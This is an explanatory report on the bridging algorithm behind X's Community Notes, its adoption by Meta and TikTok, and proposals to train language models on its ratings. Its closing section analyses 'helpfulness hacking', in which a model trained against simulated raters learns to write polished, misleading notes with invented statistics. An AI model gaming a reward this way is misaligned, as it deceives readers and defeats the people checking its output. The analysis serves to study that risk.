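# Jay Baxter's bridging algorithm as a model for overseeing and training AI

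## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add short corrections and context to other people's posts. Volunteers, called contributors, write the notes, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to everyone under its post only once people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. This approach, which researchers call bridging-based ranking, promotes items that win approval across a divide, whereas most social media feeds rank by clicks, likes and replies. Twitter launched a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. In late 2022, it expanded the system to the whole United States and then to the rest of the world.

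Jay Baxter, an engineer who had worked on Twitter's recommender systems, originally led the project's machine-learning work. *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview published in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2024, shows roughly how the team divided the labor. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product, started the project around the end of 2019, and the designer Lucas Neumann and the outside consultant Emily Thai shaped what contributors see and do. The 2022 paper that describes the algorithm has eight authors. "Baxter's algorithm" is therefore shorthand for a team's work, though he led the part most relevant to this report.

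People who work on AI care about this algorithm because they have a similar problem. Developers shape chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. No group of people can judge every output, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgments, and use its predictions as the score. That score depends on whose judgments the reward model learned from. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, including Baxter and Coleman, observe that RLHF often relies on simple comparisons by a small group of paid labelers. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI serve people whose values differ, rather than an average person who may not exist. Community Notes has for years turned contested ratings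 into public decisions on live political topics, and Li and colleagues propose training language models on its ratings.

### From counting votes to bridging

The pilot began with about 500 contributors and a plain supermajority rule, under which a note passed if 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful." The weakness of this rule was that the result depended on who chose to rate the note. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), in which Baxter and the rest of the team set out the replacement, cites research suggesting that contributors mostly choose to rate posts from the opposing political side. It also cites work that found the supermajority rule open to coordinated abuse.

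The team had decided to publish both the code and the ratings, which made its task harder. Anyone planning an attack could study the rule first, and the team had to give up likes, reposts and other private engagement data so that outsiders could rerun the calculation. Baxter recalls spending a lot of time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, before a bridging algorithm did best in the team's tests.

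### The model

A contributor who rates a note chooses "helpful," "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful." A table of all these ratings, with a row for each rater and a column for each note, is nearly empty. In the pilot data, half of all notes had four ratings or fewer. The table is now much larger but still mostly empty. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, worked with 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes and report that a typical rater scores under 1 percent of the notes. Two notes on the same post may have been rated by quite different groups of people, so their average ratings are hard to compare.

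Matrix factorization, a technique that streaming services use to guess which films a customer will like, deals with such gaps by learning a few numbers for each row and column and predicting the cells from them. In Community Notes the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u* is

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

with 1 standing for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful." The symbols mean the following:

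- $\mu$ is a constant for the whole system, the general tendency of raters to say "helpful."
- $i_u$ is the rater's intercept. A generous rater has a high one and a harsh rater a low one.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. When they have the same sign their product raises the predicted rating, and when the signs differ it lowers it.
- $i_n$ is the note intercept: the approval that remains once the other terms have accounted for what they can. It is the note's helpfulness score.

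The algorithm derives the factors from rating histories alone, without anyone entering a political affiliation. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the sign is arbitrary, since flipping all the signs leaves every prediction unchanged. A streaming service would use the whole formula to make a different prediction for each customer, but Community Notes drops the terms that depend on the rater and keeps one number per note.

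To fit the model, a computer searches for the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

$$E + \lambda_i I + \lambda_f F$$

Here $E$ is the sum of the squared prediction errors, $I$ the sum of the squared intercepts (including $\mu$) and $F$ the sum of the squared viewpoint factors. The two lambdas set how heavily intercepts and factors are penalized. In the 2022 version $\lambda_i$ was 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ was 0.03, so an intercept was penalized five times as heavily as a factor of the same size. Most of the bridging effect comes from this imbalance. If only one camp has rated a note, and all its ratings are glowing, either a high intercept or a factor leaning toward that camp could explain them. The penalty then determines how the fit divides the shared enthusiasm between the two. For raters whose factor is 1, roughly five-sixths goes into the note's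 factor, which doesn't raise its score. Once the other camp rates the note highly too, a leaning factor predicts their ratings badly, and the fit has to raise the intercept instead.

A small example shows how the algorithm differs from a vote. It leaves out the penalty and assumes the raters' factors and intercepts are already known. Ten people rate two notes. Eight have a viewpoint factor of +1 and two have −1. All the rater intercepts are 0, and $\mu$ is 0.3. All eight raters on the larger side call note A helpful, and both raters on the smaller side call it unhelpful. Note B's ratings average 0.75 on each side.

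| | Average, eight raters at +1 | Average, two raters at −1 | Average, all ten | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the model must satisfy 0.3 + $i_n$ + $f_n$ = 1 and 0.3 + $i_n$ − $f_n$ = 0, so the intercept is 0.2 and the factor is 0.5. For note B, the equation is the same on both sides of the divide, so the factor is 0 and the intercept is 0.45. Note A would win a majority vote, but bridging shows only note B, because only its intercept is above the 0.40 threshold that the team used in 2022.

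In this setup, the intercept is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, minus 0.3. Eighty more supporters at +1 would not change note A's intercept. Each group also has something close to a veto. If either group rated note B 0, its intercept would drop from 0.45 to 0.075, and even perfect ratings from the other group would raise it only to 0.20, half of what it needs. In the real system, the penalty lowers scores somewhat, especially for notes with few ratings.

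The algorithm bridges only the main divide in the data. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor, but it barely improved predictions on held-out ratings (the error fell from 0.076 to 0.073). They still expected to add dimensions as the contributor base grew. A single axis probably captures a good deal of American politics, but a note that pleases people at both ends of it can still offend a group whose disagreements are about something else, and a one-factor score gives that group no special protection.

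### From a score to a decision

In the 2022 version of the algorithm, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 became "currently rated helpful," one at or below −0.08 became "currently rated not helpful," and those in between stayed at "needs more ratings." The team has continued to revise the algorithm since setting those cut-offs, but the three statuses are still in use (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Only notes with the status "currently rated helpful" are shown to the public, and in practice a note now needs about ten ratings to reach it.

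Most notes never reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, 10.4 percent of notes by human writers were rated helpful and 9.0 percent not helpful, which leaves about four in five undecided. They counted only notes that had drawn ten ratings or reached a verdict. Wojcik and colleagues made the rule strict on purpose because they thought showing a bad note did more damage than missing a good one. The absence of a note is therefore only weak evidence that a post is accurate.

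As a safeguard, the 2022 version of the system fitted the model twice. The first pass gave every note a provisional label, and the system then dropped raters who had matched those labels less than 66 percent of the time. This comparison counted only ratings made before the contributor could have copied the outcome from published data. The system also dropped note writers whose helpful notes did not outnumber their unhelpful ones by at least five to one, or whose notes had an average intercept below 0.05. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings before the final pass. They are sensible protection against careless or malicious raters, but because the system compared raters with its own provisional labels, it would also drop an honest rater who kept dissenting from the consensus.

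Baxter listed further defenses in a conversation with Coleman published by TED (2026). Since the start of the pilot, contributors have needed a verified phone number from a trusted carrier. The system may treat accounts with nearly identical rating histories as one person, and it compares volunteers' ratings with those of randomly sampled raters to catch organized groups. New accounts remain a weakness. Goyal and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps a newcomer's viewpoint factor near zero until enough ratings accumulate, so a new partisan is treated as a neutral rater, the kind whose ratings move the score most.

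Ratings also stay open after a note appears. Baxter counts this as a strength, because a mistaken note draws attention, collects "not helpful" ratings and disappears. But a sound note can be voted down the same way. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and within about a day the note had lost its status. Nobody can prove that the appeal caused the drop, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which that channel or another made similar requests. Because of the near-veto shown in the arithmetic above, organized groups would probably find it much easier to block a note than to force one through.

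### Who can overrule the raters

No one at X can promote or demote an individual note, according to the people who built the system. "There's no override button," Baxter said in the TED conversation, and Coleman said that powerful people do complain and get the same answer. Neumann told *Asterisk* that the team had never changed the status of a single note, and that either the whole system runs or the company takes it down. Outsiders can download the code and the ratings and check that the published results follow from them.

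Notes that break the platform's rules are an exception. Coleman acknowledged in the same interview that the company would act on those, and X's help page, which states that its teams cannot edit notes, also tells users how to report notes. More importantly, the company still writes the algorithm. It chooses the penalties, thresholds, filters and conditions for becoming a contributor, and any of these can change which notes appear. It has given up the power to decide individual cases, and because the rules are public, a change made to protect one politician from embarrassment would be hard to hide.

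### Agreement and accuracy

The note intercept measures how much approval a note gets beyond what shared viewpoint predicts. No term in the model represents whether a note is true, and Goyal and colleagues state that there is no ground truth for note quality to check the intercept against. The hope is that this kind of approval correlates with accuracy.

Baxter bases that hope on raters who are predisposed to reject a given note. Every polarizing topic has some, he said in the TED conversation, and they will check the note "from every angle possible" before they call it helpful. They are in effect free and highly motivated fact-checkers, so a note they do call helpful tends to be accurate, cite primary sources and use neutral language. He had told *Asterisk* that the method almost works better on divisive topics, because raters will accept weaker writing or a weaker source when everyone already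 agrees.

The argument fails when both camps share a mistaken belief, because nobody then has a motive to check, and a note that repeats the mistake can collect approval from all sides. The ratings also cannot confirm that opponents check notes, since they record only that an opponent approved a note, not whether that person read the sources or just found the tone agreeable. And some accurate notes will fail because one side will not accept them. Coleman replies that a correct note informs few people if half its readers dismiss it as biased, and that it may reduce trust in the system. This is a reasonable defense of the product, but it means that accuracy alone does not get a note shown.

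The team's own evidence concerns persuasion more than truth, since a persuasive but false note on a true post would change beliefs just as well. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note picked by matrix factorization were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw no note. The figure was 22 percent for notes picked by the old supermajority rule. Republicans in particular found the matrix factorization notes more helpful, by about ten percentage points. However, the team used the same survey to choose its algorithm, so the 41 percent figure is probably too high. A new survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, which included some notes too weak to be shown on Twitter, found an effect of 26 percent and did not retest the supermajority rule.

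The most cited evidence on the notes' accuracy is a 2024 study of COVID-19 vaccine notes by Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*. They started with 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 657 dealt with COVID-19 vaccination, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. Evaluators working with an infectious-disease physician and a virologist graded a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged about 97 percent entirely accurate, 2 percent partly accurate and one note (0.5 percent) inaccurate. Nearly half the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and only 7 percent relied on sources such as blogs and tabloids.

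That is a very good result for anonymous volunteers. But it covers only vaccine notes, a favorable topic because the medical literature is large and, according to one of the study's authors, the notes typically dealt with obvious misinformation. Neither UC San Diego nor CIDRAP gives an accuracy rate for vaccine notes that raters turned down, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from bridging and how much from careful writers. The sample also predates September 2025, when X began admitting notes written by AI. Broader evidence points the same way but less precisely. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites research in which Birdwatch data agreed with published fact-checks significantly more often than they disagreed.

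Meta is one of the companies that have since adopted community notes. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, says the approach assumes that contributors are diverse, independent and acting in good faith, and that consensus among them can "reliably approximate accuracy." The board doubts that this holds in countries where coordinated disinformation networks have operated. Li and colleagues, including Baxter and Coleman, worry that if helpfulness and accuracy differ even slightly, a language model trained to maximize helpfulness scores could learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are shown despite being wrong.

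## How the method spread into theory and to other platforms

### From one product to a theory

While Twitter was still testing Birdwatch in the United States, Aviv Ovadya, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, argued in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) that whole social media feeds should work on a similar principle. Ovadya's starting point is that divisive material reliably gets attention, and attention brings money and power. A feed that ranks posts by expected clicks and comments therefore also shapes what politicians, journalists and entertainers find worth producing.

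He rejects two popular remedies because they leave those incentives largely in place. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. Letting users pick their own ranking gives them more control over what they see, but a politician could still gain by attacking the other side. Bridging-based ranking would favor whichever of two articles on immigration was more likely to help the opposing sides understand each other, even if the other kept people on the app longer.

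Birdwatch was one of Ovadya's few working examples of bridging, so the theory partly followed the practice. He also pointed to apparent experiments at Facebook with ranking comments by their reception across a diverse audience. The systems in his examples select items that both sides already receive well, rather than pushing posts from "the other side" at people, which some research suggests can make polarization worse. A system can find these items from patterns of reactions, without analyzing the text, which matters in countries whose languages the platforms' software handles badly. Ovadya concedes that engagement might drop at first, and that a company with a profitable feed may see little reason to risk it.

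The following year, Ovadya and Luke Thorburn turned the proposal into a general framework. They define the goal of bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation, and not to make everyone agree. A system bridges to the extent that it causes this improvement, so the same feed could be more or less bridging depending on its settings. This standard is more demanding than the one Community Notes applies to a note, because two camps can both find a correction helpful without trusting each other any more.

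The framework has three building blocks:

- A relation model represents who stands where in a population. It may be a network of connections or a map on which people with similar views sit close together.
- A signal is a number for a single item, which a system can use to rank it against others.
- A metric assesses the whole system over time, for instance by tracking whether hostility between camps is rising or falling.

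In Community Notes, the viewpoint factors are the relation model and the note intercept is the signal. The scoring formula has no counterpart to the metric, because it doesn't measure whether people on the left and right understand each other better after a year of reading notes.

The intercept is a version of what the two researchers call diverse approval, meaning approval of one item by people with differing viewpoints. They treat it as one signal among several. A platform could also check whether reactions to a post cluster at opposite extremes, train a classifier to detect contempt in the text, or run short surveys. The "feeling thermometer," a standard political science survey, asks people to rate each of their country's two largest parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the gap between the ratings indicates how polarized their feelings are. A platform could link these ratings to the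 posts people had just seen to estimate which posts narrow the gap. Surveys come closer to the stated goal than diverse approval does, but users find them a burden, so a model would have to predict most of the answers from a small sample.

Systems can measure diverse approval in different ways. Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used in public consultations on digital policy, asks participants to agree, disagree or pass on short statements written by other participants. It records these votes as +1, −1 and 0, compresses the table of votes into a two-dimensional map, and sorts participants into two to five clusters. It highlights the statements that win agreement across the clusters. Community Notes instead places its raters on a continuous line.

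YourView, a nonprofit site that operated in Australia before the 2013 federal election, scored people instead of statements. Participants gained credibility when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments, and support from credible opponents counted for more. Because each person's credibility depended on the credibility of others, the method resembled PageRank, which Baxter had also tried. YourView reported the plain percentage in favor of each policy beside a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave the most credible participants the most weight.

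### Where the theory reaches AI, and where it may fail

This work links bridging to AI briefly but explicitly. Once a system can compute a bridging signal, a developer can put it in the reward function of a machine-learning model, and training will then push the model toward outputs that score well. Ovadya and Thorburn focus mainly on recommender systems, which choose among existing items, but they add that the same ideas could apply to systems that write new text, such as ChatGPT. They made this suggestion in 2023 without offering an experiment to test it.

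They acknowledge that diverse approval can go wrong. People on the left and right may share a prejudice against a small minority, and a statement expressing it would then win approval from both sides, just as a shared factual mistake can get past Community Notes. They also worry that a feed built on wide approval may fill up with cat videos. Community Notes has some protection against blandness, because a note must add something to a particular post and raters can reject one that is pleasant but useless. A chatbot that answers open questions lacks this protection, and rewarding it for offending nobody could easily teach it to say very little.

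Some critics argue that certain divides should not be bridged, for instance where one group denies the rights of another, and that open conflict sometimes drives necessary social change. Ovadya and Thorburn take this objection seriously and leave open the question of when bridging is appropriate. They think the people affected should ideally decide, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. No formula can make that decision, and a company that adopts bridging has in effect already made it for its users.

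Measurement is probably the most serious problem for AI training. The two researchers cite an intervention that lowered animosity between partisans but raised support for partisan violence, so a team that tracked only animosity would have called it a success. They also expect people to game any measure that brings rewards, and they ask what "bridging-bait" would look like. An AI in training can try far more ways to please raters than volunteers writing notes can.

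### What Meta took from X

Meta has made the largest attempt to copy Community Notes. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its US fact-checking program, in which outside organizations reviewed posts on Facebook and Instagram. It ended the program on April 7, as the first community notes began to appear. Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) states that the rating system would start from X's open-source algorithm, which Meta might later adjust. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion, confirms that Meta built on that code.

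Meta's *Community Notes* sets out the rules surrounding the algorithm, some of which differ from those described earlier for X. Raters choose between "helpful" and "not helpful," with no middle option, and can't change a rating afterward. A published note can disappear if later ratings go against it, but its status locks after two weeks. The lock limits the kind of campaign that brought down the Jacqueline Kennedy note on X, but it also protects a bad note that lasts that long. The author of a post can ask for a further review by different contributors. Meta, like X, removes notes that break its content rules.

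Meta has been much less open than X. In April 2025 it had released neither its algorithm nor the underlying data, Poynter (2025) reported. Meta later told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish the same categories of data as X, including the text of every note, the ratings and each note's status history. By November 2026 it was publishing only a page of about 40 recent helpful notes, according to *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an article in Indicator, which investigates online deception. Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis its plans for sharing data.

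X's claim that nobody overrides the raters is credible largely because outsiders can rerun the calculation. Meta also says that the community, not the company, decides which notes appear, but users can't verify this. Nor can they see how much Meta has changed the algorithm it started with.

TikTok was more cautious than Meta, whose notes replaced its fact-checking partners. TikTok kept its partners and added Footnotes, its own version of notes for videos. At the US launch in July 2025, TikTok (2025) described a bridging-based system with nearly 80,000 qualified contributors. Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes* quotes the company as saying that the ranking was "inspired by the open-sourced system" other platforms use, which suggests a shared approach but not necessarily shared code. YouTube had announced a US pilot of viewer-written notes in June 2024.

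### Notes in place of fact-checkers

In explaining the change, Meta says it had hired experts to avoid becoming an arbiter of truth itself, but their political views influenced what they chose to check and how. It argues that a larger group with more perspectives can cover more posts, and that requiring agreement across viewpoints guards against both bias and organized campaigns. Contributors may also add context to opinions and to posts by politicians, both of which Meta had exempted from fact-checking.

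Meta also objects to the penalties that came with fact-checks, since a "false" rating often reduced a post's distribution. Notes carry no such penalty. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, considers this a weakness because a misleading post can keep spreading. On X, however, notes slow the spread without any penalty from the company. Baxter told TED that reposts fall by about half once a note appears, because users choose to share the post less, and that several outside research groups found much the same. The effect could be weaker on Meta's apps, where, as Mündges points out, part of the note is hidden behind a "more" link. On either company's platforms, a note cannot affect people who saw the post before the note appeared and don't see it again.

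In September 2026 Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes, and said that more than 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July alone. Mündges calculates this as 0.036 published notes per contributor. A low ratio is partly expected, since many contributors only rate notes, and most notes in any bridging system fail to win agreement. A year earlier, Meta had said it published 6 percent of the notes written, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. Output has clearly grown since the early months. Fifty thousand notes over the 17 months from April 2025 would average just under 100 a day, but by the fall of 2026 a Meta spokesperson gave the daily average as 240.

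Mündges also compares the 50,000 notes with the more than 49 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried a fact-checking label in 2025. This comparison is hard to interpret because the European total includes copies that software automatically matched to a claim someone had already checked. Mündges sees this matching as an advantage of the old system, and it is, especially against pages that post the same false story hundreds of times. But he is wrong that every copy of a post must go through the whole notes process again. Meta will extend a note to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree that it fits.

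A more useful measure is how often notes appear on posts that professional fact-checkers have found to be false. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a corrective note on 3.0 percent of them. The figure for X was 20.5 percent. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the US fact-checking program did, and that its system is younger than X's and needs time.

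Both sides may well be right, since volunteers can write more notes than professionals wrote fact-checks and still miss most of what the professionals would have chosen. AFP's choices are not a fair sample of all false posts, and it did not check the same posts on the two platforms, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, an almost sevenfold difference between two systems with a common origin suggests that the algorithm is only part of what makes notes work. Someone has to notice the false post and care enough to write about it, and enough people on both sides have to be willing to rate the note. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Indicator she fears that the most important claims, "especially the polarizing ones," will go without notes. She speaks for the fact-checkers Meta dropped, but the AFP figures give her concern some support.

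The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the change. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta's three apps displayed between October 4 and November 3, and used an AI model to sort them by topic. He checked 5 percent of the labels by hand and agreed with nine in ten. About a quarter of the notes (1,669) were about US politics. A relatively small number of these corrected false claims by politicians, which the old program could not have done. Many others offered unnecessary context or opinions rather than fact-checks. This isn't surprising, because contributors judge whether a note is helpful, and people on both sides can find a note helpful even if it doesn't correct anything.

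Replacing fact-checkers may also weaken the notes themselves. Research reviewed by the Oversight Board found that professional fact-checkers are among the sources that notes on X cite most often. A volunteer can link to an investigation in a few minutes but would rarely have time to carry one out. If Meta's withdrawal leads to fewer such investigations, contributors on both Meta's platforms and X will have fewer to cite.

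### Beyond the United States

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. During the test, contributors can sign up, but the public sees no notes and fact-checking continues. Meta hopes notes will eventually make the fact-checking program unnecessary, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*, but it has given no timeline. Mündges complains that Meta also hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers. The criticism is fair, because Meta can call almost any outcome a success if it doesn't set a target for speed or coverage in advance.

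Six months earlier, the Oversight Board had advised Meta on which countries to leave out. Its list included repressive states (at least until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities), countries in armed conflict, and countries with a record of large disinformation networks. In its response, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta says it already tracks many of the factors the board recommended. The board took no position then on whether notes should replace fact-checking. After Meta announced the Latin American tests, the board called notes an insufficient replacement and urged Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

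The board's most interesting worry is that X's algorithm models only a single line of disagreement, and Meta gave no sign that its own version differs. Outside the United States, the deepest divisions may run along ethnicity, religion, language or caste, or several of these at once. Because the algorithm uses only people's ratings of notes, it will learn whatever split best explains those ratings. An expert who advised the board described a country with a clear divide between liberals and conservatives, where contributors instead rate notes according to whether they support a particular soccer star. The system would then treat agreement between the star's supporters and other contributors as agreement between liberals and conservatives.

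Meta's experience shows that a competitor can copy the method. Meta took a published algorithm, announced its plan in January 2025 and was displaying notes by April. But its experience hasn't shown that copies work as well as the original. The studies of accuracy and persuasion described earlier all used notes from Twitter or X, and researchers can't repeat the full analysis on Meta's notes until the company releases the ratings.

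### From corrections to opinions

X has begun to apply bridging to ordinary posts, which brings it closer to what Ovadya proposed in 2022. In a pilot that Coleman and Baxter presented at TED, a post that wins approval from people who usually disagree is labeled "liked by people from different perspectives." Their example was a post about Delta Air Lines refusing to let members of Congress skip airport security lines until Congress funded the agency that runs them. Coleman said the pilot also finds agreement on immigration, taxes and international conflicts.

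The label does not raise a post's position in the feed, at least at first. Coleman hopes it will encourage people to write in ways that find common ground, and Baxter expects that just showing people the common ground exists will have a positive effect. That is plausible, given how much a note changes sharing even when the ranking stays the same, but neither offered results.

Bridging also serves a different purpose when people rate opinions rather than notes. Baxter's case for the accuracy of notes depends on skeptical raters who check the sources before they approve. Someone who likes an opinion has no reason to check anything, so the label is evidence that a view is popular in more than one camp, but not that it is wise or true. That may be enough for a system meant to reveal common ground, but it would be a weaker basis for deciding what an AI model should say.

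## Training AI on ratings from people who disagree

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed using the note intercept to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). They presented it as a direction for research, without an experiment. RLCF keeps the general procedure of RLHF but changes the score that a model's outputs receive during training.

### How the reward would work

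An RLCF reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a text, instead of predicting a single verdict. Training would then repeat four steps:

1. The language model writes several candidate notes for a post.
2. The reward model predicts the ratings that people with various viewpoint factors would give each note.
3. The Community Notes formula turns the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept, as if real contributors had rated the note.
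4. Training makes the language model more likely to write notes like those with high intercepts.

Suppose the candidates are notes A and B from the earlier example, and the reward model predicts their ratings perfectly. If the reward is the average rating, note A scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. If the reward is the intercept, note B scores higher, 0.45 to 0.20. The two rewards weight the sides differently. Eight of the ten raters are on the larger side, so raising that side's approval by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the average, while the same gain on the smaller side adds only 0.02. Either gain adds 0.05 to the intercept, so training on the intercept would reward the same rise in approval equally, whether it came from the two raters or the eight.

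However, bridging is weaker as a reward than as a rule for deciding which notes to show. X shows a note only if its intercept reaches a threshold, which gives each side something close to a veto. A reward has no threshold, and in this simplified arithmetic a model can raise it by pleasing one side more than it annoys the other. For example, a note that both sides rate 0.5 has an intercept of 0.20. If a rewrite raises one side's rating to 1.0 and lowers the other's to 0.2, the intercept rises to 0.30, although the note is much more partisan. A developer could prevent this by rewarding the lower of the two sides' averages.

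In the TED conversation, Baxter similarly said the model would learn to write notes "maximally likely to be found helpful by a simulated set of raters" who have usually disagreed in the past. Community Notes contributors are not a representative sample, but they far outnumber the small groups of labelers often used in RLHF, and the formula corrects for an imbalance between the two main camps.

Contributors can also suggest corrections, which show developers what is wrong with a note, while a low rating shows only that people disliked it. X has tested collaborative notes, in which an AI writes a draft and people suggest changes. In Coleman's example, a draft dated a video to 2017, and contributors corrected the year to 2022. He said such corrections can become training data, and Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes him describing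 this as "continuous learning from community feedback."

Li and colleagues imagine a future in which people get most of their information from personal AI agents that tailor everything to their existing beliefs. In their view, Community Notes would counter this by showing everyone the same context, chosen because opposing sides accept it. They call it "a potential foundation for pluralistic AI alignment," built on human deliberation. That claim goes well beyond their evidence. The ratings concern short corrections to social media posts, and Li and colleagues don't show that a reward learned from them would improve a chatbot's answers on a subject like euthanasia. "Deliberation" also overstates what most contributors do, since they rate notes without discussing them.

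### What developers have built

Using agreement between groups to shape an AI model predates RLCF. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. For this project, Collective Constitutional AI, they collected the votes with Polis, favored statements with support across the opinion groups it identified, and trained a model to follow the resulting list. The participants agreed on general principles, which the model then had to apply, whereas RLCF would score the answers themselves. A principle such as fairness can win wide support partly because people interpret it differently, and they may disagree again when they see a particular answer.

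*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of RLCF's reward, though it came before the RLCF proposal. De and colleagues built a system that combines several unsuccessful notes on a post into a better one. Roughly nine in ten posts with at least one proposed note never got a note that the public could see. De and colleagues thought this was partly because some notes sounded partisan and others contained only part of the necessary context.

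For each post, their system used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 100 candidate notes from different combinations of the existing notes. It discarded any that were argumentative or speculative, introduced new links, or ran longer than 280 characters. To score the rest, it drew a simulated jury at random from real contributors and used a neural network to predict how each juror would rate each note. The network's inputs were numerical summaries of the post and the note, plus the juror's viewpoint factor and intercept. The team trained it on 2.1 million past ratings. The system then ran the predicted ratings through the Community Notes formula and chose the note with the highest intercept.

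De and colleagues first tested the jury on existing notes. In 70 percent of cases, it picked the note that real raters had scored highest on a post, almost twice the rate of random guessing. They then recruited 42 Americans, split evenly between left and right, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Each person saw 12 of the posts and didn't know which note was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time, and their ratings gave Supernotes an average intercept of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes.

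These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the system would do on an ordinary post. The team used only posts for which the simulated jury had scored the Supernote above both the best existing note and the 0.40 threshold. The average score from real participants was 0.32, below that threshold. Part of the gap probably comes from the formula's penalty, because each note received only about five ratings. Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted score out of 100 also tends to favor notes whose appeal the jury has overestimated. Reinforcement learning on the jury's scores would favor such errors much more strongly.

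A second experiment, with 20 participants and 40 posts, compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same language model. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the simulated jury had added nothing. The jury therefore helped, but much of the advantage over human notes probably came from using a language model to combine those notes. Neither experiment trained the language model on the jury's scores or independently checked the notes for accuracy.

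X has also trained language models on Community Notes data. Its Community Notes team runs an AI note writer called the Community Writer, which includes two customized versions of Grok, the company's language model. One, CN Grok, has extra training in researching and writing notes, according to Miller and colleagues. The other, the Helpfulness Rejector, predicts whether a draft will reach Helpful status. The system uses these predictions to discard weak drafts, and is more lenient when demand for a note is high.

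This sounds similar to RLCF, but Miller and colleagues don't use that name. They say the training drew on information about what people had previously found helpful. They don't specify the training algorithm, the reward or the amount of data, or say whether they used simulated raters with opposing viewpoints. The description would also fit a model that had simply learned to imitate past Helpful notes.

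It is also unclear how much the training improved the notes. The Community Writer drafts notes with both CN Grok and a standard model, Grok 4.20. When drafts from both pass its filters, it submits the one from CN Grok, and on a random 10 percent of posts it may submit the other too. Comparing these pairs would be useful, but Miller and colleagues don't report separate results for the two models. It still would not isolate the effect of training, because Grok 4.20 works from a much more detailed prompt.

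Other developers may not be allowed to run the missing experiment. Li and colleagues present the Community Notes data as an open testbed for new training methods. But in June 2025, X prohibited developers from using its content to train or fine-tune "a foundation or frontier model" (Vidonne, 2025, *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*). X's developer agreement, updated in October (X, 2025), defines this content as posts, profiles and any other data X provides through its programming interface or "by any other means authorized by X," which appears to include the published notes and ratings. Outsiders can still use the data to check how X selects notes, but X may be the only company that can use them to train a large language model. Meta hasn't released its ratings, so those aren't an alternative.

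### Approval and truth

The most serious danger in RLCF is polished but misleading notes, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking." They expect it to become harder to detect as models improve, because a capable model can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

Simulated raters make the problem worse. Baxter counts on skeptics to check the sources, but the Supernotes jury predicted ratings from the text without opening any links. An invented statistic with a respectable-looking source could therefore score as well as a real one, and if a model were trained against such a jury, no skeptic would check the model's sources. The Helpfulness Rejector may do better, since it can search the web and open links, but Miller and colleagues don't report how often it catches false notes.

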